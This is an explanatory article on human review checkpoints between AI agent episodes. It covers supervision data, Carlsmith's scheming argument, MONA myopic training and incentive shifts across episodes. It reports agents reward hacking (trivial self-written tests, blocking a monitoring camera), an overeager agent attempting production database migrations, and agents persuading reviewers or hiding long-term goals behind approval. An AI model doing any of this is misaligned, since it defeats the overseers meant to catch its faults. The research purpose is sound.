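# Human review checkpoints between AI agent episodes and the limits of reviewer attention

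## What is a human review checkpoint between AI agent episodes?

A human review checkpoint is a point in a long AI project where work stops until a person has examined an AI agent's output and approved, rejected or amended it. Checkpoints divide a project that would take an agent days into a series of shorter runs, with a human review between them. They are meant to limit how far ahead any single agent has reason to plan, since its job ends at the checkpoint, and to let people catch mistakes before more work depends on them. Most of what researchers know about checkpoints comes from software development, which adopted agents first.

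### Agents, episodes and handoffs

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot replies with text and the person decides what to do with it. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) describe how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. A user delegates a task with several steps, and Codex inspects files, runs commands and changes documents or code to complete it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more briefly as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Much of the public data on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

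An agent episode is the period from when an AI agent receives a task to when it stops and hands over its work. For example, a developer might tell the agent that European invoices come out one cent short and ask it to fix the problem. The agent searches the code, then repeatedly tries changes and runs the tests. After some minutes or hours, it stops and reports.

A handoff is the point where one episode's work passes to the next episode or to a person. Handoffs exist partly because a model can process only so much text at once. Some tools deal with this limit by compaction, which condenses the conversation so far into a summary and continues from there. The programmer behind slhck.info (2026) stopped using compaction for long tasks because it was hard to see which facts and assumptions were kept in the summary. The programmer found that an explicit document for a fresh agent worked better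 and created a natural pause to question an assumption or change direction.

In an engineering post on long-running applications, Anthropic uses the term "handoff artifact" for what one agent episode passes to the next, and says it must contain enough information for the next agent to continue the work. When a person reviews the work, they also read the artifact, which then includes all the evidence available to the reviewer: the changed work itself, a summary, test results and anything else that helps them judge it.

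A handoff becomes a review checkpoint when nothing may build on the work until a person decides. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, use "human-in-the-loop checkpoint" more broadly, for any point where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input, which would include a question in the middle of a task. A review checkpoint, as defined here, occurs only between episodes.

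In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, the developer Holloran (2026) describes a home setup that comes close to the pure form. A small computer wakes five times a day and starts Claude Code on eight software projects. The agent opens pull requests, which are proposed code changes that wait for review. Holloran reads them and merges them into the project's main code, and the next run starts from the updated code. Because the runs start on a timer, an unread pull request does not stop later runs, but they start from code that lacks its changes.

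### An example: moving the billing records

Suppose a company wants to move its billing records from an old database to a new one, and the job takes an AI agent 40 hours of running time. The company could start the agent on Monday morning and look at the result on Wednesday. Or it could divide the job into eight five-hour episodes and have a person review the work after each one. The agent would design the new tables in an early episode, write and test the program that copies the records in later ones, and prepare the switch to the new database in the last.

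The example is invented but plausible. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a 25-hour Codex run and Claude Code projects that lasted several days. The danger is also real. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists, among incidents inside the company, an agent that attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure or contents) on a production database, the live one a business depends on. Anthropic attributed this to an overeager model taking initiative its user had not intended.

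The 40 hours are machine time, whereas capability tests such as those of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, usually measure how long a task would take a human. An agent may take twenty minutes to finish a task that would take a human five hours, or it may spend five hours mostly waiting for tests to run.

### Four kinds of approval

"A human approves it" can refer to four quite different decisions. In the billing project they would look like this:

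| Approval | When it comes | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | During an episode, before one action | A single command, such as one that deletes a table | Whether that command runs |
| Plan approval | Before the agent edits anything | A written proposal for the new tables and the order of work | Nearly everything, for the price of rewriting some text |
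| Review checkpoint | After each five-hour episode | Finished work, with a summary and test results | That episode's work and the next episode's task, but not effects that have already left the project |
| Merge or release decision | Before the work enters the main code or customers depend on it | The assembled result | Whether and when it goes live; a new design now means redoing many hours of work |

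The permission prompt is the checkpoint that most users of coding agents know. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Manual mode stops the agent before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network. The prompt appears before the action takes effect, so the user can block something irreversible. But it gives the user a narrow view, so a command to delete a table looks the same whether the table is a scratch copy or the only record of last year's refunds.

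Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands but doesn't change the source code until the user approves a written plan. The user can approve the plan and let the agent proceed, approve it but check each edit, send it back with comments, or edit it directly. Correcting a plan takes less work than correcting finished code, but a plan can miss problems that only appear during the work. For example, the agent may discover three hours in that the old database stores refunds as negative invoices.

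At a review checkpoint, the reviewer judges what the agent has done rather than what it plans to do. The code exists, the trial copy has run, and the reviewer can check whether the totals match. But the reviewer cannot undo some actions, such as an email that the agent sent to customers in the second hour. Such actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions by Anthropic's business customers, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, a project of a thousand actions would still contain about eight, and work on live billing records could well contain more.

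A checkpoint often coincides with the decision to merge or release, which is probably why people confuse the two. Each of Holloran's reviews is also a merge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the robotics company Nuro has agents work on research overnight and return finished pull requests for review by morning. In the billing project, the two decisions are separate. Seven of the eight reviews approve work that no customer will use yet, and the reviewer only has to decide whether the next episode can safely build on it. The decision to go live requires reviewing all 40 hours of work together.

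The number of approvals is a poor indicator of whether a project has checkpoints, because a team can approve two hundred permission prompts a day without ever examining a finished piece of work, or turn off every prompt and still read each episode's output carefully.

### How people supervise agents now

Most agent runs are far too short to need a checkpoint. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so one episode may contain several. The median turn took about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. Anthropic takes the smooth climb across model releases as a sign that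 growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed, along with better models.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* gives somewhat newer figures, from companies' Claude Code records up to late April 2026. The median turn lasted one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. Jellyfish counts the time an agent spends waiting, and one run of more than three hours was mostly an agent waiting for automated tests to finish. The companies also differ from Anthropic's users at large, so the figures are not evidence of a doubling since January. It may be more telling that in 83% of the longest turns a person was active for at most 30% of the time. A five-hour episode would be exceptional in either set of records, but Anthropic's covers only interactive sessions, so it leaves out unattended runs like Holloran's.

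Supervision changes as people gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval, with no permission prompts, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that the data would look much the same if experienced users took on harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption also shows only that somebody was watching at that moment, so the interruption rate doesn't measure how much users missed the rest of the time.

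Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Each instruction led to around ten agent actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The reviewer at an end-of-episode checkpoint therefore sees most of the execution decisions for the first time.

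In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses them. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. Anthropic suspects that many users were approving prompts by reflex. The 97% alone cannot establish this, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. The higher rejection rate for plans is some evidence of reflexive approval, though a plan also gives a person more to disagree with. Since then, automatic approval has become Claude Code's default, with a second model checking actions instead of the user.

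Three terms describe how a review may fail. Habituation is the decline in a reviewer's attention after repeated, mostly harmless requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Rubber-stamping is approving work, for whatever reason, without examining it closely enough to notice a fault.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's later estimate that agents completed 35% of tasks of that size without help in October, up from 13% in March. As people intervene less during an episode, a larger share of their contact with the work comes at the end.

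Some people have many episodes to review. Johnston and colleagues found that in one week of June 2026, 28.6% of Codex users inside OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point, while about two thirds of users elsewhere never ran two at once. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours a day, and at the 99th percentile it was about 71 hours a day, spread over several agents. OpenAI is an unusual workplace, with no limits on staff use, so these numbers hint at where heavy use leads more than they describe ordinary offices.

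### Why the two purposes can come apart

A checkpoint can limit how far ahead an agent plans without catching its mistakes, or catch its mistakes without limiting how far ahead it plans. Even if the billing agent has no goal beyond its five hours, it can still treat Japanese yen as though they had cents and divide every yen amount by a hundred. If a tired reviewer approves the result, customers in Japan get the wrong bills.

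A reviewer could find and correct every wrong amount in all eight reviews without shortening the plans of an agent that is working towards something after the handoff. Such an agent might leave notes that steer the next agent, or choose a table design whose benefit comes only in episode six. It may even take particular care over whatever the reviewer is likely to check.

Anthropic's post on building auto mode lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, it follows instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads, or it pursues a goal of its own. A short horizon helps mainly with the last of these, and only if the end of the task limits what the model aims at, which depends on how its developer trained it. The other three can cause harm within minutes. A reviewer could in principle catch any of the four if the evidence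 is in the handoff artifact and the reviewer looks at it.

Splitting a run into episodes and having a person review it can each be done without the other. A script could end the billing agent's run every five hours and start a fresh agent on the next part, which would keep each agent's task just as short without anyone reading the work. A person could also read the log of one unbroken 40-hour run as it grows and catch the yen error on the first afternoon.

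## Does a checkpoint limit how far ahead an agent plans?

A checkpoint limits how far ahead an agent plans only if the agent's training also stopped giving reward at that kind of point. A company can interrupt its billing agent every five hours, but the interruptions don't remove the aims and habits the agent learned from its developer's training.

Developers train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes behaviour that scored well more common. The score is called the reward. If it depends on how a long task turns out, training favours early actions that lead to a high reward later, including actions that nobody intended.

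### The span of time that training rewards

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examined whether advanced AI systems might behave well in training as a way to gain power later. Much of the argument depends on what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, the span of time after an action during which the action's consequences can affect how training adjusts the model. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can be much shorter than six months but not longer, because nothing that happens in August can affect an adjustment made in June.

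Developers also use the word "episode" for whatever unit seems natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith warns against assuming that this unit matches the incentivized episode. For example, a developer might treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an episode, because language models learn by predicting the next token. But with the usual model design, training also rewards computation that helps predict later tokens.

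An agent episode is another unit that people choose for convenience. Suppose the billing agent's developer trained it on week-long software projects and gave one reward at the end of each. Training then favoured anything in Monday's work that raised Friday's score. If the company now stops the agent every five hours, the agent has a smaller task and fewer opportunities, but its training still shapes how it uses them. Suppose instead that the developer scored each training run at handoff, and nothing afterwards could change the score. Then the company's five-hour episodes resemble the conditions in which the agent learned, though the product would look the same to the company as in the first case.

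A pause for review during deployment can later become part of training. If the developer uses reviewers' approvals and rejections as rewards for the next model, the incentivized episode for that data ends at the review. If the developer instead waits to see whether each project succeeded and rewards all eight episodes accordingly, the incentivized episode covers at least the whole 40 hours, however many reviews took place.

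Strictly limiting the period in which a model can earn reward doesn't guarantee that its goals will be limited to that period. A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after the incentivized episode ends. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It might learn the goal of getting coins within ten minutes, or of getting as many as possible over all time, and both goals could earn the same reward. Goals may also lack time limits by default. A model that has learned to solve maths problems may keep the goal of solving a problem after its five minutes run out.

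Training does discourage such a goal when pursuing it reduces reward. If the model spent its five minutes writing a letter that urged the world to solve the problem within a century, it would score badly, and training would make that behaviour rarer. Developers can deliberately set up choices between short-term reward and a long-term goal. But this works best before the model understands that it is in training, because a model that understands this might take the short-term reward to protect its long-term goal.

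### Why longer horizons may be riskier

By definition, training on month-long episodes doesn't support beyond-episode goals any more directly than training on five-minute ones. Carlsmith nonetheless expects such goals to be somewhat more likely after training on long episodes. A model that has practised month-long tasks is used to reasoning about distant consequences and predicts them better, so it already has more of the skills that a goal about the distant future would use. Carlsmith admits that this is partly a hazy intuition and offers no experiment to support it.

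Developers can also use short episodes to train an AI for long-term results. A supervisor who can't wait a year to see whether an AI's advice raised a company's profits might instead reward advice that looks likely to raise them. Carlsmith thinks this carries the same risk and adds another, because a forecast is a noisier signal than the result. The supervisor may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not that it will also do a lot of harm to other people. The supervisor would then give equal rewards to models with quite different long-term goals.

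A review checkpoint that feeds into training fits this description closely. The reviewer who approves the billing agent's table design has to judge whether it will serve seven later episodes. Rewarding the agent based on that judgement may teach it to care about the whole migration, which is presumably what the company wants, or about something else that looked the same to the reviewer.

A long project doesn't always need an agent with long-term goals. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and has no idea how. An AI proposes a plan, then a next step, then another as circumstances change. Carlsmith assumes the AI cares only about the reward for its current proposal and isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If the person can recognise a good next step without being able to think of one, the AI's best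 way to earn reward is to propose steps that actually lead towards the billion. Carlsmith suggests thinking of such an AI as a succession of agents, each working over a very short time.

This is close to the ideal for checkpoints, but the example starts with an AI that already plans only a short way ahead. The person's review steers the AI without shortening its planning horizon.

Carlsmith lists several reasons to remain pessimistic. Some of the tasks that matter most for AI safety may be too hard for people to check, let alone carry out. Developers may not know how to build a system that cares only about the short term. Somebody could fairly easily turn a powerful short-sighted agent into a dangerous long-term one. In the billing project, a script that automatically approved every handoff would partly do this. Developers may also get better results by training long-horizon agents directly,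 which would leave the short-sighted ones unused.

Still, Carlsmith considers shorter training tasks a fairly simple way to reduce the danger. He estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a model that is somewhat above human level, pursues goals, understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods on long real-world tasks.

### MONA: ending the reward at each step

In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a training method around short horizons and tested it at Google DeepMind. The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, but part of that reward comes from an overseer who judges how useful the step will be later. Paul Christiano proposed a forerunner in 2014, approval-directed agents, which would learn from an overseer's approval of their actions instead of from the outcomes.

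MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through an undesired strategy whose steps work only in combination. An early step may look harmless to a reviewer and may weaken the evaluation of a later step.

In ordinary RL, an agent at step i learns to choose the action with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

up to the last step of the task. Here rᵢ is the reward for the current step, the other terms are rewards for later steps, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A purely myopic agent maximises rᵢ alone, which is the same as setting γ to zero. A MONA agent also maximises only the current reward, but that reward has two parts:

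r = rᴵ + rᴬ

The immediate reward, rᴵ, might be a score for passing tests. The approval reward, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that the agent in the billing project can choose among three table designs in the first episode, and that γ is 1.

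| Table design | Reward now (rᴵ) | Rewards in later episodes | Approval (rᴬ) | Ordinary RL | Myopic | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 5 | 20 | 0 | 25 | **5** | 5 |
| Careful: stores each record's currency | 4 | 24 | 3 | 28 | 4 | **7** |
| Rigged: a later check will compare the new records with themselves | 4 | 30 | 0 | **34** | 4 | 4 |

Ordinary RL favours the rigged design because the later check will always pass. The purely myopic agent picks the quick design and leaves problems for later. The MONA agent picks the careful one because the reviewer can see why storing the currency will help. This works even if the reviewer doesn't detect the rigging, because the rigged design gives the reviewer no reason to prefer it.

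Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about the agent's incentives. An agent has a control incentive over some quantity if it could get more reward by controlling that quantity directly. They draw the task as a diagram, with arrows from each action to the state of the work, from each state to the next, and from each state to its reward. A control incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the action, through the quantity, to a reward that the agent is maximising. In ordinary RL, such paths run through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent isn't maximising any later reward, so it has a control incentive only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

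The theorem is about incentives and doesn't guarantee behaviour. A myopic agent could still stumble into a long hack if the first part happened to earn reward by itself, though Farquhar and colleagues consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than hacks that training actively searches for. A longer horizon also doesn't always lead to a higher total reward. In one small example in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to earn the best possible total, 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

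Between MONA and ordinary RL lies what they call M-step myopia, in which the agent maximises

rᴵᵢ + γrᴵᵢ₊₁ + … + γᴹrᴵᵢ₊ₘ + rᴬᵢ₊ₘ₊₁

The formula counts immediate rewards up to M steps ahead and uses the overseer's approval in place of everything after that. Raising M generally makes the agent more capable but also gives it more room for multi-step hacks. Lowering the discount factor γ would make later rewards count for gradually less, whereas this formula leaves them out completely. Later rewards can still influence the agent indirectly, because training on them changes how it will act at the next few steps, which affects what pays off now. Farquhar and colleagues expect this effect to be hard to predict but probably milder than ordinary long-range optimisation.

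### What the experiments found

In the test-writing experiment, the agent, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash), first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The reward for the code depended mainly on the share of the agent's tests that the code passed. The agent could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but very easy.

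Farquhar and colleagues gave the ordinary RL agent and the MONA agent the same scores. The only difference was that ordinary RL also let the reward for the code influence how the agent wrote tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was reward hacking heavily. When asked for a function to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it wrote code that always returned one fixed value. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and sorted the list properly.

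The ordinary agent earned more of the reward that training measured, but did worse on a separate set of good tests that neither agent had seen. Both agents tried hacking strategies during training, but only the ordinary agent learned to rely on them. The pattern held across ten runs of each method. The set-up was somewhat artificial, since the prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Without that instruction, the model was already so good at these problems that training had little to improve.

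The other main experiment used a grid world, usually four squares by four, in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns one point per box and loses 0.01 points per step, for up to 50 steps. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to get only one box in. But it can block the camera with one box and then get both boxes into the hole.

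In this world, Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon from one step to the full 50. They computed the approval from a policy that did the task as intended, and in some versions added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in a single box, but with long horizons it learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon let it do so without hacking.

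With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval did. A careless human reviewer may therefore be worse than none at preventing hacking. Farquhar and colleagues also started one agent from a policy that always hacked, and it stopped hacking after MONA training. The method can therefore correct existing behaviour, at least when that behaviour lowers the agent's reward.

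Heath (2026) followed up the camera experiment in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the data the DeepMind team had released, Heath found that ordinary RL hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while MONA never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one, made of two simple models that estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to hacking. The best agent trained with this overseer never hacked, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

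That result is hard to interpret because Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each set-up once. The learned overseer may have restrained the agent, or it may only have failed to teach the agent anything, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack.

The evidence that MONA works comes from two-step language tasks and a toy world, mostly with overseers designed to give good approval. Those settings are very different from an agent episode in which a model runs hundreds of commands and a busy person approves the result.

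### Why approval must not wait for results

The billing reviewer may catch more mistakes by waiting to approve the new tables until the next episode has used them. But using that delayed approval as a training reward brings back the incentive that MONA removes.

The table of designs shows why. Suppose the reviewer waits until the project ends and sets approval equal to half the rewards from later episodes. The quick design then scores 5 + 10 = 15, the careful one 4 + 12 = 16 and the rigged one 4 + 15 = 19. The agent still learns only from its current reward, but that reward now depends on later results, so the rigged design again scores highest.

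In their third experiment, on loan decisions, Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA prevented a two-step hack that ordinary RL produced. The hacking returned when approval depended on the decision a frozen model made next. The frozen model wasn't learning, so the agent could not cooperate with a future version of itself, but it could still learn to prepare work that led the frozen model to the rewarded answer. In a chain of billing episodes, the next agent could take the frozen model's role, even if it came from another developer.

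Overseers can rely on outcomes to different degrees. In the safest approach that Farquhar and colleagues describe, overseers ask how they would finish the task themselves and approve a step only if it would help them do so. This rules out many good ideas that the overseer couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues usually recommend that the overseer predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without watching what it does next. Overseers could also consult a prediction market or a research team, but a forecast of high reward may not reveal that the agent will earn it by cheating. Running the rest of the task in a simulator makes the overseer's judgment depend more on outcomes. If the overseer plays out the whole task in the real world and rewards the agent for the result, MONA becomes ordinary RL again.

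Step length also matters, because MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm in a single step. If training gives a single reward for five hours of work, the agent can still learn hacks that take four hours to set up, even if the reward stops strictly at the handoff. Shorter steps leave less room for such hacks but take more reviewer time.

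In a modified camera world, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera's view. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. The same presumably holds for real projects, but nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest hack in a billing migration would take, so a developer has to guess cautiously.

### What a short horizon leaves untouched

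An agent that optimises only for the current step can still cheat within that step. In the test-writing experiment, the agent could have written code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer, without preparing for this in the first step. Farquhar and colleagues think such hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, but they call this a pragmatic argument. The argument depends on the overseer being able to judge a single step well.

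The agent also has a reason to persuade the person who approves its work, because under the theorem it still has a control incentive over the approval reward. In the billing example, a good enough explanation might convince the reviewer that the rigged design deserves 5 points of approval. The rigged design would then score 9 and beat the careful design. Letting the agent explain its step before the overseer decides can make approval better informed, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can also make single-step hacking more likely. At a checkpoint, the agent's best opportunity to persuade the reviewer is the same summary that helps the reviewer understand the work.

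MONA also does not remove goals that a model already has. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo for the point that a model with a developed character may pursue hacks that its RL training never encouraged. In the camera world, MONA did remove an existing hacking habit, but that habit reduced the model's reward at each step. A model with a long-term goal might earn full approval at every checkpoint while it waits for a chance to act on the goal, so training would not penalize the goal.

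MONA may add to this problem. It relies on short episodes and an overseer who rewards steps for their expected long-term value, an arrangement that Carlsmith thought might give agents beyond-episode goals. Both arguments can be right. MONA removes the reward for setting up a later hack that the overseer doesn't understand, but an agent that constantly earns approval for helping the rest of the project may come to care about that work, and perhaps about what follows it. The MONA experiments measured what the agents did in their tasks, so they can't establish what the agents came to care about.

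### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

Critics of myopic training, Ngo among them, doubt that it makes much difference whether a reward comes from predicted or observed consequences. Part of their case is mathematical. Let A(s, a) be the approval for taking action a in situation s. Now define a reward for moving from s to the next situation, s′:

R(s, a, s′) = A(s, a) − γ max A(s′, a′)

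The last term is the highest approval available for any action a′ in the new situation. An ordinary long-horizon agent adds up its rewards over time, so if it acts optimally, the approval subtracted at one step is added back at the next. The total value of taking action a in situation s is then exactly A(s, a). The myopic agent with approval A and the long-horizon agent with reward R therefore have the same best behaviour. If approval accurately reflects long-term value, both agents do well by working out long-term consequences, even though the myopic agent maximises only its immediate approval.

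Carlsmith argues in a note that if an overseer could predict the results of an action perfectly, training on those predictions would adjust the model exactly as training on the actual results would. Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" only for results that have actually happened, but adds that accurate predictions could still produce agents that plan far ahead.

Defenders of myopic training can accept all of this, because their argument is about what happens when the overseer is wrong. If a reward for results contains a mistake, a long-horizon agent has reason to look for a multi-step strategy that exploits it, possibly one that no person would have thought of. If the reward is based on approval instead, each step has to look worthwhile to somebody at the time. Critics reply that to judge the steps of a very capable agent, an overseer has to anticipate much of what it will do later,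 and may be misled by the agent's plan in the process. The dispute remains open, but it matters less for the billing reviewer, who can understand a table design, than for people who oversee work they don't understand.

Short horizons also reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of move 37 in the second game, which experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA with perfect foresight would find the best possible strategy, and that if approval reflects how well an expert would carry on from each point, MONA does at least as well as copying the expert. But they say MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary RL. In January 2025 they proposed it for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They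 didn't recommend it for the systems of the day, because people could probably still detect and correct those systems' hacks.

### Incentives that cross from one episode to the next

A developer may wrongly believe that reward stops at the checkpoint. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test for this. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect in a version of the prisoner's dilemma played against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. The researchers set the discount factor γ to zero, so a truly myopic agent would always defect.

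With a basic RL algorithm, agents did learn to defect. The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Agents that happened to cooperate scored higher when agents were compared, so the process copied them. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but selection among agents favoured giving up reward now for more later. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons.

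Q-learning, another common method, failed in three of five runs even without any such selection, with the agents still cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. An agent that cooperates now usually cooperated at the previous step too, so its current reward often includes the benefit of that earlier choice. The estimate includes that benefit as if the current action had produced it.

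A developer of coding agents could create a similar incentive by rewarding each episode separately and then keeping whichever version of the model completed the most whole projects. Carlsmith expects this selection to be weaker in many cases than the direct adjustments of training, and discounts looser forms, such as researchers trying several methods and keeping the best. Krueger and colleagues showed that selection can override a myopic reward, but they used very simple agents, so their results don't show how often this happens in large models.

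Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves agents among parallel copies of the environment so that one agent's sacrifice benefits another. For coding agents, the equivalent might be having a different learner take over after every handoff in training. In the small tests, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the basic algorithm, although cooperation sometimes reached 20% with small populations and very frequent comparisons. Swapping did not work well in a simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests shift faster and further.

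## How long should an agent work between reviews?

The best episode length balances the time people spend on reviews against the work an agent wastes by building on an unnoticed mistake. With the invented figures below, the best length is five hours, and any length from three to eight hours raises the total by less than 10%. The calculation counts only reviewers' time, so it leaves out the safety reason for short episodes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that longer tasks give an agent more chances to tamper with oversight.

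### A simple model

The model is an illustration. It measures every cost in hours of a reviewer's time and uses these quantities:

- L is the length of an episode, in hours of agent running time.
- a is the fixed cost of a review, such as opening the project and remembering where it stood. In the example it is 0.25, or 15 minutes.
- b is the reading time for each hour of agent work, here 0.05, or three minutes.
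- λ (lambda) is the number of faults per agent-hour, here 0.1, or one every ten hours.
- c is the cost of repairing one hour of spoilt work, here 0.2, or 12 minutes.

A fault spoils everything the agent does from that moment until the next review, when the reviewer catches it. Since a fault can occur at any point in the episode, it spoils L/2 hours on average. An episode contains λL faults on average, so repairs cost λL × c × L/2. Adding the review, a + bL, and dividing by L gives the cost per agent-hour:

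a/L + b + λcL/2

Longer episodes spread the fixed cost over more work but let faults spoil more of it. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, at

L* = √(2a/(λc))

The reading cost b doesn't appear in L*, because somebody has to read each hour of work however long the interval is. With the example's numbers, L* is √(0.5/0.02) = √25, or five hours.

| Episode length (hours) | Fixed cost | Reading | Spoilt work | Total per agent-hour | Agent-hours one reviewer covers in a 6-hour day |
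|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.555 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.310 | 19 |
| 2.5 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 34 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 34 |

With five-hour episodes, the 40-hour billing project takes one reviewer exactly one day: two hours getting back into the project, two reading and two making repairs. With half-hour episodes, it would take 22 reviewer-hours, almost all of them spent getting back into the project 80 times.

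Halving or doubling the five hours raises the total by only 17%. Because the formula takes a square root, errors in the inputs also lead to proportionally smaller errors in the episode length. A team that thinks faults are four times as common as they are will choose episodes half as long as it should, which raises the total by the same 17%.

The formula overestimates the reviewer time needed for very long episodes because it can count the same spoilt hour more than once. For a single 40-hour run, it predicts four faults that each spoil 20 hours, for a total of 80 spoilt hours. Counting each hour only once raises the best episode length to about six hours and cuts the single run's reviewer time from 18 hours to about eight. But about 30 of the agent's 40 hours would be wasted, and the model doesn't account for the agent's time or late delivery.

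### The same formula for crashing computers

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents. A computer that crashes during a long job has to start again unless it has saved its progress, and saving takes time too. In 1974, Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, complained that people were choosing the interval by rules of thumb with no real justification. Young assumed that failures came at random and derived the interval that loses the least time:

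interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) contains a newer derivation of the same result. In the review model, a/c replaces the time it takes to save a checkpoint, and 1/λ is the average time between faults.

Young tried the formula on an IBM computer that ran two jobs at once and failed 19.5 times a week, or about once every 14.7 hours for each job. Saving took 15 seconds, so the best interval between saves was 21 minutes.

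The formulas match, but a crash loses the work before it and an agent's fault loses the work after it. A crash destroys everything done since the last save, and Young assumed that the operators noticed it at once. An agent's fault spoils later work, and nobody notices until the review. Either failure loses half an interval of work on average. If the billing team can't tell where the fault began, though, it may have to discard the whole episode. The expected loss then doubles to L hours per fault, and the best length drops from 5 hours to 3.5.

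### When reviewers miss faults

So far the reviewer has caught everything. Suppose instead that each review catches a given fault with probability d, whatever happened at earlier reviews. A fault then survives until the (1/d)th review on average. It spoils half an episode before the first review and a full episode for each further one, so the average loss is L(1/d − 1/2) hours, and the best length becomes

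L* = √(a/(λc(1/d − 1/2)))

When d = 1, this is the earlier formula. When d = 0.5, a fault spoils one and a half episodes on average, and the best episode length falls to 2.9 hours. One reviewer can then cover 27 agent-hours a day instead of 40, or 24 if episodes stay at five hours.

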